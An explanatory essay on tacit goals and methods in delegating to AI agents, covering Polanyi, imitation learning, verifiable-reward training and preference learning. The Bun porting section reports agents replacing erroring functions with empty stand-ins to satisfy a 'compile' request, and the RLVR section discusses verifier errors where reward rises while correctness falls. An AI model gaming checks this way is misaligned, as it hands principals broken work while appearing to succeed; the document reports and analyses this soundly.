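# Tacit goals and tacit methods in delegating to AI agents

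## Two things a person may be unable to say when delegating

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and chooses some of those steps itself. A person who delegates a task to an agent has to convey how to do the work and what it should produce, but may be unable to put one or the other into words. These two problems have different remedies. People who cannot explain a method can often still show it. People who cannot describe the result they want may be able to recognise it, but not if they have yet to decide what they want.

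Suppose a café owner asks an agent for a new menu and supplies the dishes and prices. She can't explain how to typeset a page, such as how much space a column of prices needs or why a heading looks too heavy over a short list, though she can tell a clean page from a botched one. She would also know at once whether a draft suits her café, and would reject a black and gold design that belongs in a steakhouse. But she has no view on the tone of the descriptions until she sees drafts. She might find "Green lentils, bay, shallot" elegant, but she might have liked a chatty paragraph about her grandmother's lentils just as much if she had seen it first.

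The typesetting is a *tacit method*, a procedure that someone can carry out, or whose result they can check, but that they cannot state as rules. The look and the tone are both *tacit goals*, outcomes that she cannot describe in advance and recognizes only when she sees candidates. The look is a *formed goal* because she already has the want and judges drafts by it consistently. It would still be formed if she found the words for it. The tone is an *unformed goal*, a want still so open that it could settle differently depending on how she encounters drafts.

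The owner is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for and whose approval its work should earn. Developers train such agents partly on records of human work and human opinion. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of someone doing the task, such as a designer laying out a menu. A *comparison label* records which of two outputs a person preferred. Developers can use many human judgements, often comparison labels, to train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores outputs as a proxy for what people want.

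### Polanyi's paradox

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from skills. Polanyi knows how to ride a bicycle and swim, but he cannot tell anyone how he keeps his balance or stays afloat. His best-known statement of the idea, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is that "we can know more than we can tell".

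Polanyi also used the way attention works to explain why an expert may be unable to describe her method. A person who grasps a whole relies on many particulars while attending to their joint meaning. Polanyi holds that nobody can rely on a particular and focus on it at the same time, and that a particular loses its meaning when it gets a person's full attention. A typesetter who stares at the gap between two letters, for example, momentarily stops seeing the page. On this account, the expert is silent about her method because she cannot examine what she is relying on while she relies on it, and her silence has little to do with modesty or a poor vocabulary.

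In *Commitment to Science*, a lecture given at Duke University, Polanyi (1964) considers a case where the method is written down. A learner who has never seen a car memorises a driving manual, then sits at the wheel, matches the words to the pedals, and starts practising. He can drive only once the manual is at the back of his mind and his attention is on the road. If the traffic moved a thousand times more slowly, he could perhaps consult the manual at every step. At normal speed he cannot, because a person can attend explicitly to hardly more than ten things at a time, and a split-second decision at the wheel draws on many more. Polanyi adds, following Kant, that no system of rules can prescribe how to apply its own rules. Every stated method therefore depends on something unstated, and the difference between following a manual and having absorbed it is one of degree. Calling a method "stated"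 can only mean that someone has stated enough of it for whoever is doing the work.

The economist David Autor named the paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) and used it to explain which jobs had resisted automation. Conventional programming requires someone to write out a task's steps. This is possible for bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly, but not for cleaning a hotel room or arguing a case in court. The jobs that could be written out were mostly in the middle of the wage scale and the others at its two ends, so Autor could connect Polanyi's observation to a pattern economists had already noticed, in which employment grew at the top and bottom and shrank in the middle. He saw two ways to automate the remaining tasks. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until stated rules are enough, as in a warehouse laid out for robots, or they can train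 machines on human examples so that the machines infer the rules people apply without knowing them. Language models trained this way now routinely write persuasive paragraphs, which Autor had listed among the tasks people understand only tacitly.

Autor's paradox concerns methods. A hotel manager may be unable to say how to clean a room fast and well, but she and everyone else know what a clean room is. Autor's argument doesn't require that people have trouble saying what they want from the work, and readers who know Polanyi only through economics could easily conclude that he never raised that problem either.

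### Looking for what one cannot describe

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) reports that his theory began with scientific research, where he found that no rules explain how anyone finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. A scientist at that stage cannot say what she is looking for, because if she could, she would nearly have found it.

Plato had raised this difficulty in the *Meno*. Socrates proposes to look for the definition of virtue, and Meno asks how he can search for something when he has no idea what it is. Even if Socrates happened upon it, Meno asks, "how will you know that this is the thing you did not know?" (in the translation Haslanger uses for teaching in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*). Socrates turns the challenge into a dilemma in which a person can search neither for what he knows, because he already has it, nor for what he does not know, because he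 does not know what to look for.

Polanyi takes this up in *The Tacit Dimension*, in a passage that Rekveld, in *more Meno*, copies out. All research starts from a problem, and to see a problem is to see something hidden, to have an inkling that things nobody has yet connected hang together. If all knowledge were explicit, meaning that its owner could state it clearly, the dilemma would be unanswerable and nobody could so much as have a problem. Yet people have posed problems and solved them for more than two thousand years. Polanyi concludes that they know important things they cannot tell. (Plato's own way out was that the soul remembers what it learned in past lives, an explanation which, Polanyi notes, hardly anyone has accepted.)

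Polanyi's argument claims too much. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) objects that the paradox, as Polanyi words it, is easily resolved without any appeal to tacit knowing. That is surely right for a large class of searches. "Knowing what you are looking for" can mean having the thing or having a test for it, and the dilemma works only if these are the same. Someone who wants the prime factors of a long number can state exactly what would count as an answer without having the answer, so explicit knowledge is enough to start that search. The café owner also has a test, because she can apply it to any draft put in front of her, but she couldn't write it down. Polanyi's conclusion therefore holds for searches like hers.

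Polanyi's lecture also suggests what kind of knowledge this is. Every dog differs from every other dog in each particular, and no formal procedure justifies calling them all "dogs", yet people do so reliably. Polanyi treats this as tacit knowing, in which a person relies on an awareness of many individual dogs to attend to what the dogs jointly mean. "Suits my café" could be a similar concept, which the owner has built up over years of standing in the room. If so, a formed goal like hers is tacit knowledge in the full sense, and her inability to describe it doesn't mean it is vague.

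When an agent can produce drafts quickly, someone who can recognise what she wants but not describe it can search for it among them. Polanyi grants that some problems can be solved by surveying all the possible solutions, though he thought this procedure "soul killing" for gifted minds. An agent can write two hundred menus in a morning, and the owner can look through them for as long as her patience lasts. But she will find the right one only if her standard doesn't change while she looks.

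In Polanyi's view, what a scientist is looking for does stay fixed. She can put forward a problem only if she is convinced that there is something real to discover, over which she has no control. He quotes Einstein on the years before relativity, when there was "a feeling of direction, of going straight towards something concrete". The owner choosing a look for her menu may have a modest version of that feeling as drafts get closer to or further from what she wants, but she has no such target when she chooses the tone.

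Polanyi did notice that standards can form in the course of discovery. He says relativity helped shift physicists' taste towards more abstract mathematical harmonies, and so helped create the standard by which people came to admire it. He denied that this made the standard arbitrary. He said that values picked as if from a menu have no authority over the person who picks them, whereas an original mind accepts the authority of new values in the act of creating them. It is doubtful how far this helps with lentils, because in Polanyi's account an external reality constrains the physicist's new taste, while a café has only its customers, who are a less strict check. His answer to Meno covers goals that already exist to be found, and it leaves the owner's lack of a view on tone largely unresolved.

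### Method and goal vary separately

A task can have a stated or a tacit method whatever the condition of its goal, which gives six combinations.

| | Goal stated | Goal formed but unstated | Goal unformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method stated** | Total last month's receipts by supplier | Mix paint by the shop's formulas, in a green the customer can pick out but not name | Book a fortnight's holiday for someone with no idea where to go |
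| **Method tacit** | Type out a doctor's handwritten letter word for word | Restore a faded photograph until it looks like the customer's grandmother | Write a wedding speech for someone unsure whether it should be funny |

A person's goal can be unformed even when the work is easy, as in the holiday example. Each step of booking is just a form to fill in, but nobody can finish the job well without the traveller's input. In the doctor's letter example, the goal is clear but the method is hard to describe. Few people could say how they read bad handwriting, but anyone who knows what the doctor wrote can check the result, and the typist needs nothing further from the person who asked.

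Most real jobs fall into several cells at once. On the menu, correct prices are a stated goal, while typesetting, look and tone each present a separate difficulty. When a draft is wrong, the remedy depends on which part failed. Crooked columns are a failure of method, and more examples of good typesetting would help. If the page is well typeset but in the wrong spirit, the agent needs the owner's verdict on other pages. If she looks at four competent drafts and says she doesn't know, neither better typesetting nor a closer reading of her instructions will help.

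### Telling a formed goal from an unformed one

The owner's confidence is poor evidence that she already had a preference, because a person can feel sure of one she has only just made up. A better test is whether her judgements stay the same when she sees the candidates again, in another order, or described differently.

Suppose the agent shows her twenty pairs of drafts on Monday and the same twenty on Thursday. If she answers at random, she will agree with herself on about ten. If she always favours the first draft, she will agree with herself on all twenty, and the agent will detect the pattern only by swapping the order within each pair, which will reverse every choice. The agent can also change how it describes a draft. If she likes a draft when it is called "traditional" and dislikes it when it is called "plain", she is responding to the words rather than the draft. Psychologists have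 also found that some people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. They attribute such results to *constructed preferences*, which people form while answering or choosing and which can therefore change with how the question is put.

The test can mislead. She may flip between two drafts because they are nearly equal by a settled standard. She may change her answer because she has learned something since Monday, for instance that the café will open in the evenings. Or she may remember her earlier answers and stick to them out of pride, though new drafts that vary the same features would reduce that risk.

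More seriously, passing the retest doesn't show that she had the goal before she saw Monday's drafts. If those drafts gave her a taste for terse descriptions, she will pick terse ones on Thursday in any order and under any label. Retesting her can't reveal whether she had that taste beforehand. To find out whether first drafts shape tastes, an experimenter would need to randomly assign different ones to many comparable owners. If the owners' later tastes followed the drafts they saw first, most of them had no settled taste to begin with.

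None of this gives a sharp line between formed and unformed goals. The owner may have no view on tone and still be certain that she wants no puns, and she might end up preferring anything that her certainties don't rule out. Polanyi remarks that people partly understand a thing before they fully understand it, and wants are probably partly formed at some stage too. It is usually more useful to ask which features of the result she judges consistently than whether her goal is formed.

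### Elicitation and formation

*Elicitation* is interaction that brings out a want the principal already has. *Formation* is interaction during which she comes to have one. They look alike from the outside, since in both the agent shows a draft, the owner says "yes, like that", and the agent records the answer. But elicitation can produce a wrong conclusion, because there was a fact about what suits the café before the agent asked. There was no such fact about the tone. Whether the agent opened with terse descriptions and left her happy with terse ones, or did the same with chatty ones, it made no mistake about what she had wanted beforehand. An objection to how it went about this would have to be about something other than inaccuracy.

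What an agent can learn, and from what, depends on where the missing information exists. A typesetter's know-how shows in finished pages and recorded working sessions, and a system may be able to learn it from those even though no typesetter could write out the rules. What suits this café is a matter of its owner's judgement, which comes out when she has something to judge; menus that other cafés liked offer hints at best. She has not yet worked out what tone she wants, so an agent can't learn it from demonstrations, which show how other owners' menus ended up, or from comparison labels, which record which of two drafts somebody preferred on the day.

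## Learning a method that nobody can state

A typesetter who can't explain how she lays out a page can still let someone record her doing it. Autor expected machines to learn tacit methods from such recordings. A machine can also learn without her example if something can check whether the page came out right.

### Copying an expert

The simplest way to learn from recordings is *behavioural cloning*. A developer splits the recordings into pairs, each with a situation and the action the expert took in it. For the typesetter, the situation might be a half-finished page and the action a four-millimetre shift of the price column. The developer then fits a model that predicts the action from the situation. The result is a *policy*, a rule that returns an action for any situation. The agent applies the policy repeatedly, each time to the page as its last action left it. Nobody has to write down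 how to set type, or even how to score a page. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this is much of the method's appeal, because showing a task is often simple where designing a score for it is hard.

The trouble starts with the loop. During training, every situation comes from the expert's work. Once the policy runs, its own actions determine what it faces next, and one odd choice can leave a page unlike any in the recordings, where the policy is more likely to choose badly again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound in this way, with a bound on the damage that grows as the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the exact form. Let ε be the probability that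 the policy departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert reached. If the task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The square appears because the first mistake can come at any of T steps and can then spoil up to T of them.

Suppose the policy departs from the typesetter's choice with probability ε = 0.001 at each of T steps. If each mistake spoils only the step where it happens, the expected number of bad steps is Tε. If a mistake also spoils every later step, the probability that step t is bad is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, the chance that a mistake has happened by then. The expected number of bad steps is the sum of these probabilities over all T steps.

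| Expected bad steps | 100-step job | 200-step job |
|---|---|---|
| Each mistake spoils one step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Each mistake spoils the rest of the job | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| The bound, T²ε | 10 | 40 |

Doubling the job doubles the damage if the page recovers and nearly quadruples it if it doesn't.

### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

More recordings of an expert may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space where the kart can fall off at any point. Extra laps from the human expert didn't improve the policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a bad position.

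Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer first clones the expert as before, then lets the learner drive and records the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the action she would have taken. The developer adds these new pairs to the old ones, trains again on all of them, and repeats. In some versions the expert also drives for part of each early run, since a beginner left alone may spend the whole run in situations that are useless for training. In the racing game, a round was one lap, or about a thousand images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did.

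DAgger's bound on the extra cost is about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the job if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can always put things right with three extra steps, the bound for the 200-step job above is 0.6 plus the constant, provided the learner can get its error rate down to one in a thousand on those messier pages. But if she can't undo the mistake, as when a menu has already gone to the printer, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

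DAgger's queries are also elicitation, but of a skill rather than a want like the café owner's. Perhaps nobody has ever asked the driver what she would do with the kart half off the track at this bend, but she can already drive, and her answer is a sample of that competence. It can also be wrong, meaning that the kart falls off anyway.

How much this matters depends on the task, and the quadratic growth is less general than it seemed in 2010. Foster and colleagues analyse cloning with a different training score, the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probable it made the expert's action. They assume that the learner's class of policies includes the expert's, and that the expert follows one fixed rule throughout and always acts the same way in the same situation. Under these assumptions, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in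 proportion to the task's length, and DAgger-style querying can't improve on that without further assumptions. If the expert's choices vary at random, the gap can again grow with the square of the length.

The results look worse for continuous actions, such as the angle of a robot's joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes seemingly harmless tasks in which the damage grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites this result as proof that no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent that growth. These are worst cases, though. Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walker that also had continuous actions, and the clone's shortfall against the expert did not grow with the length of the walk once they had scaled the reward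 for length.

Recent work on software agents offers evidence that it helps to ask the expert about situations the learner itself has reached. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to fix faults in real programs, with a larger model as the expert. With plain imitation of the larger model's successful runs, the small models solved 22.9% and 23.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. With DAgger, they solved 27.3% and 29.8%. For the smaller of the two, the researchers also measured how far its choices strayed from the expert's in situations it had reached itself. Under plain imitation this gap shrank and later widened again, while under DAgger it stayed small, as the theory would predict. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a cheaper variant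 in which the expert model takes over at a random point in the learner's run and finishes the job. Few typesetters would label every turn of every run, as a larger model will.

### What demonstrations leave out

Both bounds include the expert's own cost. A clone that copies a typesetter perfectly will also copy her habit of crowding the last line, and nothing in the training data marks that habit as a fault.

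The pairs also contain no reasons. If she leaves a wide right margin because this café's printer trims too much, the recording includes the margin but not the printer problem. A learner may copy the margin for a café with a better printer, and more recordings from the first café would only confirm the habit. The learner also doesn't always have the information the expert has. In a second experiment by Ross and colleagues, using Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner had only features of the screen.

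Some of an expert's knowledge never shows in her behaviour because she avoids the situations that call for it. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations contained no example of Mario pressed up against one. The cloned controller often got stuck in that position. DAgger fixed this by letting the learner get into that position and asking the planner what to do there. The same method would reveal what a typesetter knows about mistakes she never makes, but only if the learner makes them.

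### Trial and error against a check

None of these limits applies if the learner doesn't copy anyone, as in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In the training loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model generates several candidate answers to each question, a program called a verifier scores each answer as 1 or 0, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the answers that passed and less likely to produce the others.

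Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, scoring 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and two attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm, uses these differences to adjust the model. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of any success in eight attempts. Trial and error therefore tends to require a model that can already do the task some of the time, an ability it often gets from imitation.

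*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fields where the check is available: mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives group relative policy optimisation as a prominent example of the approach, used in systems including the language models DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, and treats the search for rare successes as the main difficulty. Li and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in 2026, when training with verifiable rewards moved their two small models only from 11.2% to 11.6% and from 7.7% to 8.2%. These results can't be fairly compared with DAgger's, because this training used 293 tasks and DAgger's used 2,338, but they do show that having a check doesn't guarantee progress.

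Because the score depends only on whether an attempt passes, the learner may arrive at a method that no human uses. If nobody can state that method either, one tacit method has replaced another, and the check is the only way to judge it. The developer can partly control how far the learner departs from human methods. The training objective in the *Hitchhiker's Guide* penalizes drift from a reference model, and if that model learned from human text, the penalty keeps the learner closer to human methods.

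The method depends on the check being right. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* says the method's key advantage is that it has no learned reward model to exploit, and names one remaining failure, solutions that pass the check without being correct. This failure can be serious. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out conditions under which a model's reward rises while its correctness falls, and show that what a developer can observe during training is in general not enough to detect this. They propose auditing some answers for real correctness and feeding the results back into training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that a program's verdict is hard to game when the check equals the goal.

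### Porting Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used AI agents to port all 535,496 lines to Rust in eleven days in May 2026. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he is an interested party. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which confirms that the port is in use but not how it was made.

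The target was fixed because the new Bun had to behave like the old one and pass the tests the old one already passed. Those tests were written in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged against either version, and on one platform they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Nobody skipped or deleted any tests. The old code also showed, file by file, everything Bun did.

The agents decided much of how to reach that target. They wrote the Rust, proposed how long each piece of memory should live, decided where to move code with circular dependencies, and worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. Part of the method was stated, because they followed a porting guide that came out of three hours of conversation between Sumner and the model. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code was wrong.

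Sumner still had to decide what kind of port he wanted. He chose to convert everything at once because he knew from an earlier port that piecemeal conversion leaves temporary code behind. He chose Rust that looked like the old Zig over more natural Rust so that his team could still maintain it. He also had to watch for work that met the letter of a request but not its intent. When told to get the code to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to give the reviewing agents a rule to stop these workarounds. When the tests passed, he checked by hand that they were really running. He was confident enough to merge the code but not yet to release it.

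That caution was sensible, because the port introduced 19 known regressions despite the tests. In one, a line of Zig both performed an action and checked the result. The Rust version looked the same, but Rust drops that kind of check from release builds, so the action was dropped too. Conversely, an existing test required an error when Bun read a file nested 25,000 levels deep, and the Rust version failed it by reading the file successfully, since it needed less memory per level. Nobody could tell from the tests alone whether that was a fault.

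No model was learning from rewards during the port. The agents already had their skills, and they used the compiler, the tests and each other to find their mistakes. So the case is evidence about delegation more than about training. It mainly shows how much of the method a person can leave to agents once the goal is fixed.

### A standard that is already settled

Sumner had a fixed target because the old Bun existed before work on the new one began. Learning a method requires a similar reference point, whether through reinforcement learning or imitation. A verifier can return 1 or 0 only after someone has decided what counts as passing, and for subjective tasks *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* falls back on learning from people's preferences. Imitation needs no written standard, but it treats the expert's action as the right answer, and DAgger depends on the expert having a right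 answer each time she is consulted again.

The café owner knows how to typeset her menu, but she may not have a similar competence for its tone. A developer could stop her at each half-finished draft and ask how the next dish should read. She would probably answer each time, and the model would fit her answers. But if she would have answered differently after seeing different drafts, her answers don't reflect a competence that the model could learn, even with more of them.

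## Learning a goal that the principal recognises but cannot state

The café owner can't describe the look she wants, but if the agent shows her a cream menu and a black and gold one, she can say which is closer. From enough of these choices, a developer can work out scores that predict which drafts she will choose, and then train an agent to produce drafts that score highly.

### Turning choices into scores

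The usual way to get from choices to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each draft has a score, r, and the probability that a person prefers draft A to draft B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If she prefers A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, so the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability. The formula also predicts her choices between pairs she hasn't seen. If she prefers A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, A scores 2.2 points higher than C, and she should choose A over C 90% of the time.

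A reward model, usually a neural network, extends this to drafts that nobody has judged. During training, the developer adjusts the network to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, so nobody has to name the quality that the scores measure. Each choice adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. If the network gave the draft she picked a 75% chance, the penalty is 0.29. If it gave that draft only 25%, the penalty is 1.39, and the scores change more.

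### The backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. One task was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. No human has the right body to demonstrate this, and it isn't clear how to write a formula that rewards it.

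While Hopper moved under its current policy, a program showed a person pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The person chose one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. The program fitted a reward model to all the answers so far, scoring each clip by the sum of the predicted rewards for its moments. To allow for carelessness, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.

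After 900 comparisons of clips, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and had a word for what they wanted, but the learner received only their choices. Someone with no word for a backflip could have taught the learner to do one with the same 900 answers, provided they judged the clips as consistently.

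People could grade the backflip only by watching it, so the researchers also tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method used 700 human comparisons and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. It did worse on the Atari game Q*bert, where human comparisons never got the agent past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The method also failed when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. Like DAgger's queries, the comparisons have to cover the learner's current behaviour as it changes.

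### Learning one person's taste

A café owner is unlikely to make 900 comparisons for one menu. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method that produces many comparisons from fewer than ten texts that a person has written or corrected. DITTO briefly fine-tunes a language model on these texts, has the model write its own versions, and assumes that the person would prefer their own text to any of the model's. Seven examples with ten attempts at each give 70 comparisons without asking the person any questions. The model trains on these comparisons and writes new versions, and the process repeats, with later attempts counted as better than earlier ones. The training step uses the Bradley-Terry formula but adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

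In a test of DITTO, 16 people each supplied four sample emails. Each person then made 20 blind comparisons between emails that different methods had generated for new tasks.

| Method | What the person supplied | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Four emails | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | Four emails | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the person's own instructions | A prompt they wrote and revised | 46.9% |
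| GPT-4 with the task alone | Nothing further | 27.3% |

Many of the participants were doctoral students who were used to prompting, yet their instructions did slightly worse than their examples when given to the same model. Newer models may follow written instructions better than GPT-4 did. But models also seem to lose part of a style when they put it into words. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a successor to DITTO that needs no fine-tuning and often beats it by a significant margin. In the same experiments, asking a model to analyse the style of the examples and then follow its own analysis did not consistently improve results. A method that searched for the best written prompt did worst of all. It produced sensible advice about rhetorical devices and easy vocabulary, but this advice helped the model less than the examples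 did.

DITTO relies on people being able to produce what they want, or at least to repair a draft until it is right. The café owner could do that for an email but not for the look of her menu, so for the menu she would have to choose between drafts or bring in menus she admires.

### Learning from edits

Writing samples from scratch is also a burden, as *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) points out, whereas people correct drafts anyway. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) use those corrections in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. In their framework, PRELUDE, an agent writes a draft, the user edits it, and the agent tries to reduce the editing needed over time. After each substantial edit, their algorithm, CIPHER, uses a language model to infer a preference that would explain the edit, and stores it. For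 a new document, CIPHER retrieves the preferences inferred for the most similar past documents and adds a summary of them to the prompt.

Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. It also beat an agent that had past edits in its prompt. Agents that inferred a single preference for all documents did worse on summaries than the agent that learned nothing, because the user wanted different things from different kinds of document.

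That user was GPT-4, working from written preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Because every preference existed in words before the first draft, the results can't show how well edits convey a preference that the user can't put into words. In a small test, seven human judges preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best competing method in 73.3% of pairs. They preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of a model that was given the written preference in only 23.7% of pairs, so CIPHER had missed much of the preference.

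Later work keeps much of this design. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes PROSE, a 2025 extension that infers preferences from writing samples, and PLUME, a test set for it whose preferences, such as alliteration and second-person narration, also have names. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) adds a simulated "weak user" who acts on only some of its preferences in each edit. Real people probably do this too, so a sentence that the owner left alone may be one she likes or one she couldn't be bothered to fix.

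Two other projects avoid describing the person in words. *Small Is Enough* (2026) has a language model rewrite a person's own paragraphs in generic machine prose, then trains a small add-on to turn the machine version back into the original. The add-on learns the difference between her prose and the machine's, and in use it receives only a paragraph to rewrite, with no instruction. *Personality Latents* (2026) represents each person by a learned code that steers an otherwise unchanged model. The code carried a writer's traits into new text better than written prompts did, and most of the advantage came from refining the code for each individual rather than using a network's first estimate. However, the traits were those of the Myers-Briggs personality test, and a model could match someone's introversion and still write an email she would never send.

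A few examples seem to provide most of the benefit. Shaikh and colleagues found that DITTO's win rate was 11.9% higher with three examples than with one, and only 15.4% higher with seven. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests how well a language model can predict one person's judgements of other texts from that person's own examples. Four examples were significantly better than one, but eight were not significantly better than four. This plateau could mean that the model has learned the person's taste, or that it can't learn the rest from more examples of the same kind.

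### Different wants behind the same choices

Suppose every menu the owner has approved was both sparse and hand-lettered, and every one she rejected was crowded and typeset. A score for sparseness and a score for hand-lettering would each predict her choices perfectly. A sparse, typeset menu would score high on the first and low on the second, but judging more pairs like the old ones won't show which score matches what she wants.

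Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, met this problem early. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. The set is large, and it includes a reward of zero for everything, because any behaviour is optimal under that reward. They proposed picking the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This breaks the tie and gives the algorithm a single answer, but it adds no evidence about the person.

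Some of these differences between reward functions don't affect which behaviour is best. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves it unchanged, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Other differences do change it, though perhaps only in situations the expert never reached. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether the ambiguity matters. It groups together all the reward functions that would have produced the same data, and the ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same result in the intended use. The paper shows that the ambiguity of most kinds of data passes this test when the agent only has to find the best behaviour in the setting where it learned.

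The ambiguity can cause problems when the setting changes. Suppose the owner's printer delivers half her menus matte and half glossy, at random, and she keeps using him. Perhaps she doesn't care about the finish, and both are worth 0 to her. Or perhaps she loves matte, at +1, and hates gloss, at −1. The average is 0 either way, so her choice to keep using him is consistent with both. Now a second printer offers 90% matte. His menus are still worth 0 on average if she doesn't care, but 0.8 if she loves matte. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of data that includes expert demonstrations, what the agent has learned can leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the new setting works differently. In the printer's case, the owner can resolve the ambiguity with a different kind of evidence, by comparing a matte menu with a glossy one directly.

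Skalse and colleagues also show that a judge who sometimes errs can reveal more than one who never does. If the owner always picks A over B and B over C, her choices reveal only the order. If she picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 55% of the time, the formula puts A 1.1 points above B, and B only 0.2 above C. The size of these gaps matters if the agent can either print B or hire a designer who is equally likely to deliver A or C. With C at 0, B is worth 0.2 and the designer 0.65 on average, so the agent should hire the designer. If the gaps were reversed, B would be worth 1.1 and the agent should print it. But this works only if her errors follow the formula exactly, becoming more frequent as the options get closer in value, and if there is enough data to measure the percentages.

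### Telling what someone wants from how well they choose

So far the owner has chosen what she wants, apart from random slips. Now suppose she looks at two drafts of the menu on a bright screen and picks thin grey type over heavy black. She may like thin type so much that she doesn't mind if guests struggle to read it. Or she may want a menu that people can read and have forgotten how dim the café is in the evening. In the second case her choice was a mistake by her own standard, and an agent that learns from it will repeat it.

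*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is how she turns wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The owner who picks grey type may want it and choose well, hate it and reliably choose what she hates, or want nothing and pick it by reflex. Her choices would be the same in all three cases, so an observer who knew how she would act in every situation still couldn't tell which was true.

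Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't rule out the silly ones. Putting a minus sign in front of the rewards and another in front of the planner turns a sensible account into its opposite and makes the description barely any longer. The account in which she wants nothing is simpler still, because it needs only a list of what she does. A sensible account also has to specify her biases and how strong each one is. Their claim that sensible accounts are therefore more complex is a conjecture, for which they give mostly informal arguments, and measures of simplicity depend on the language of the description. But the minus-sign argument doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a want from its opposite.

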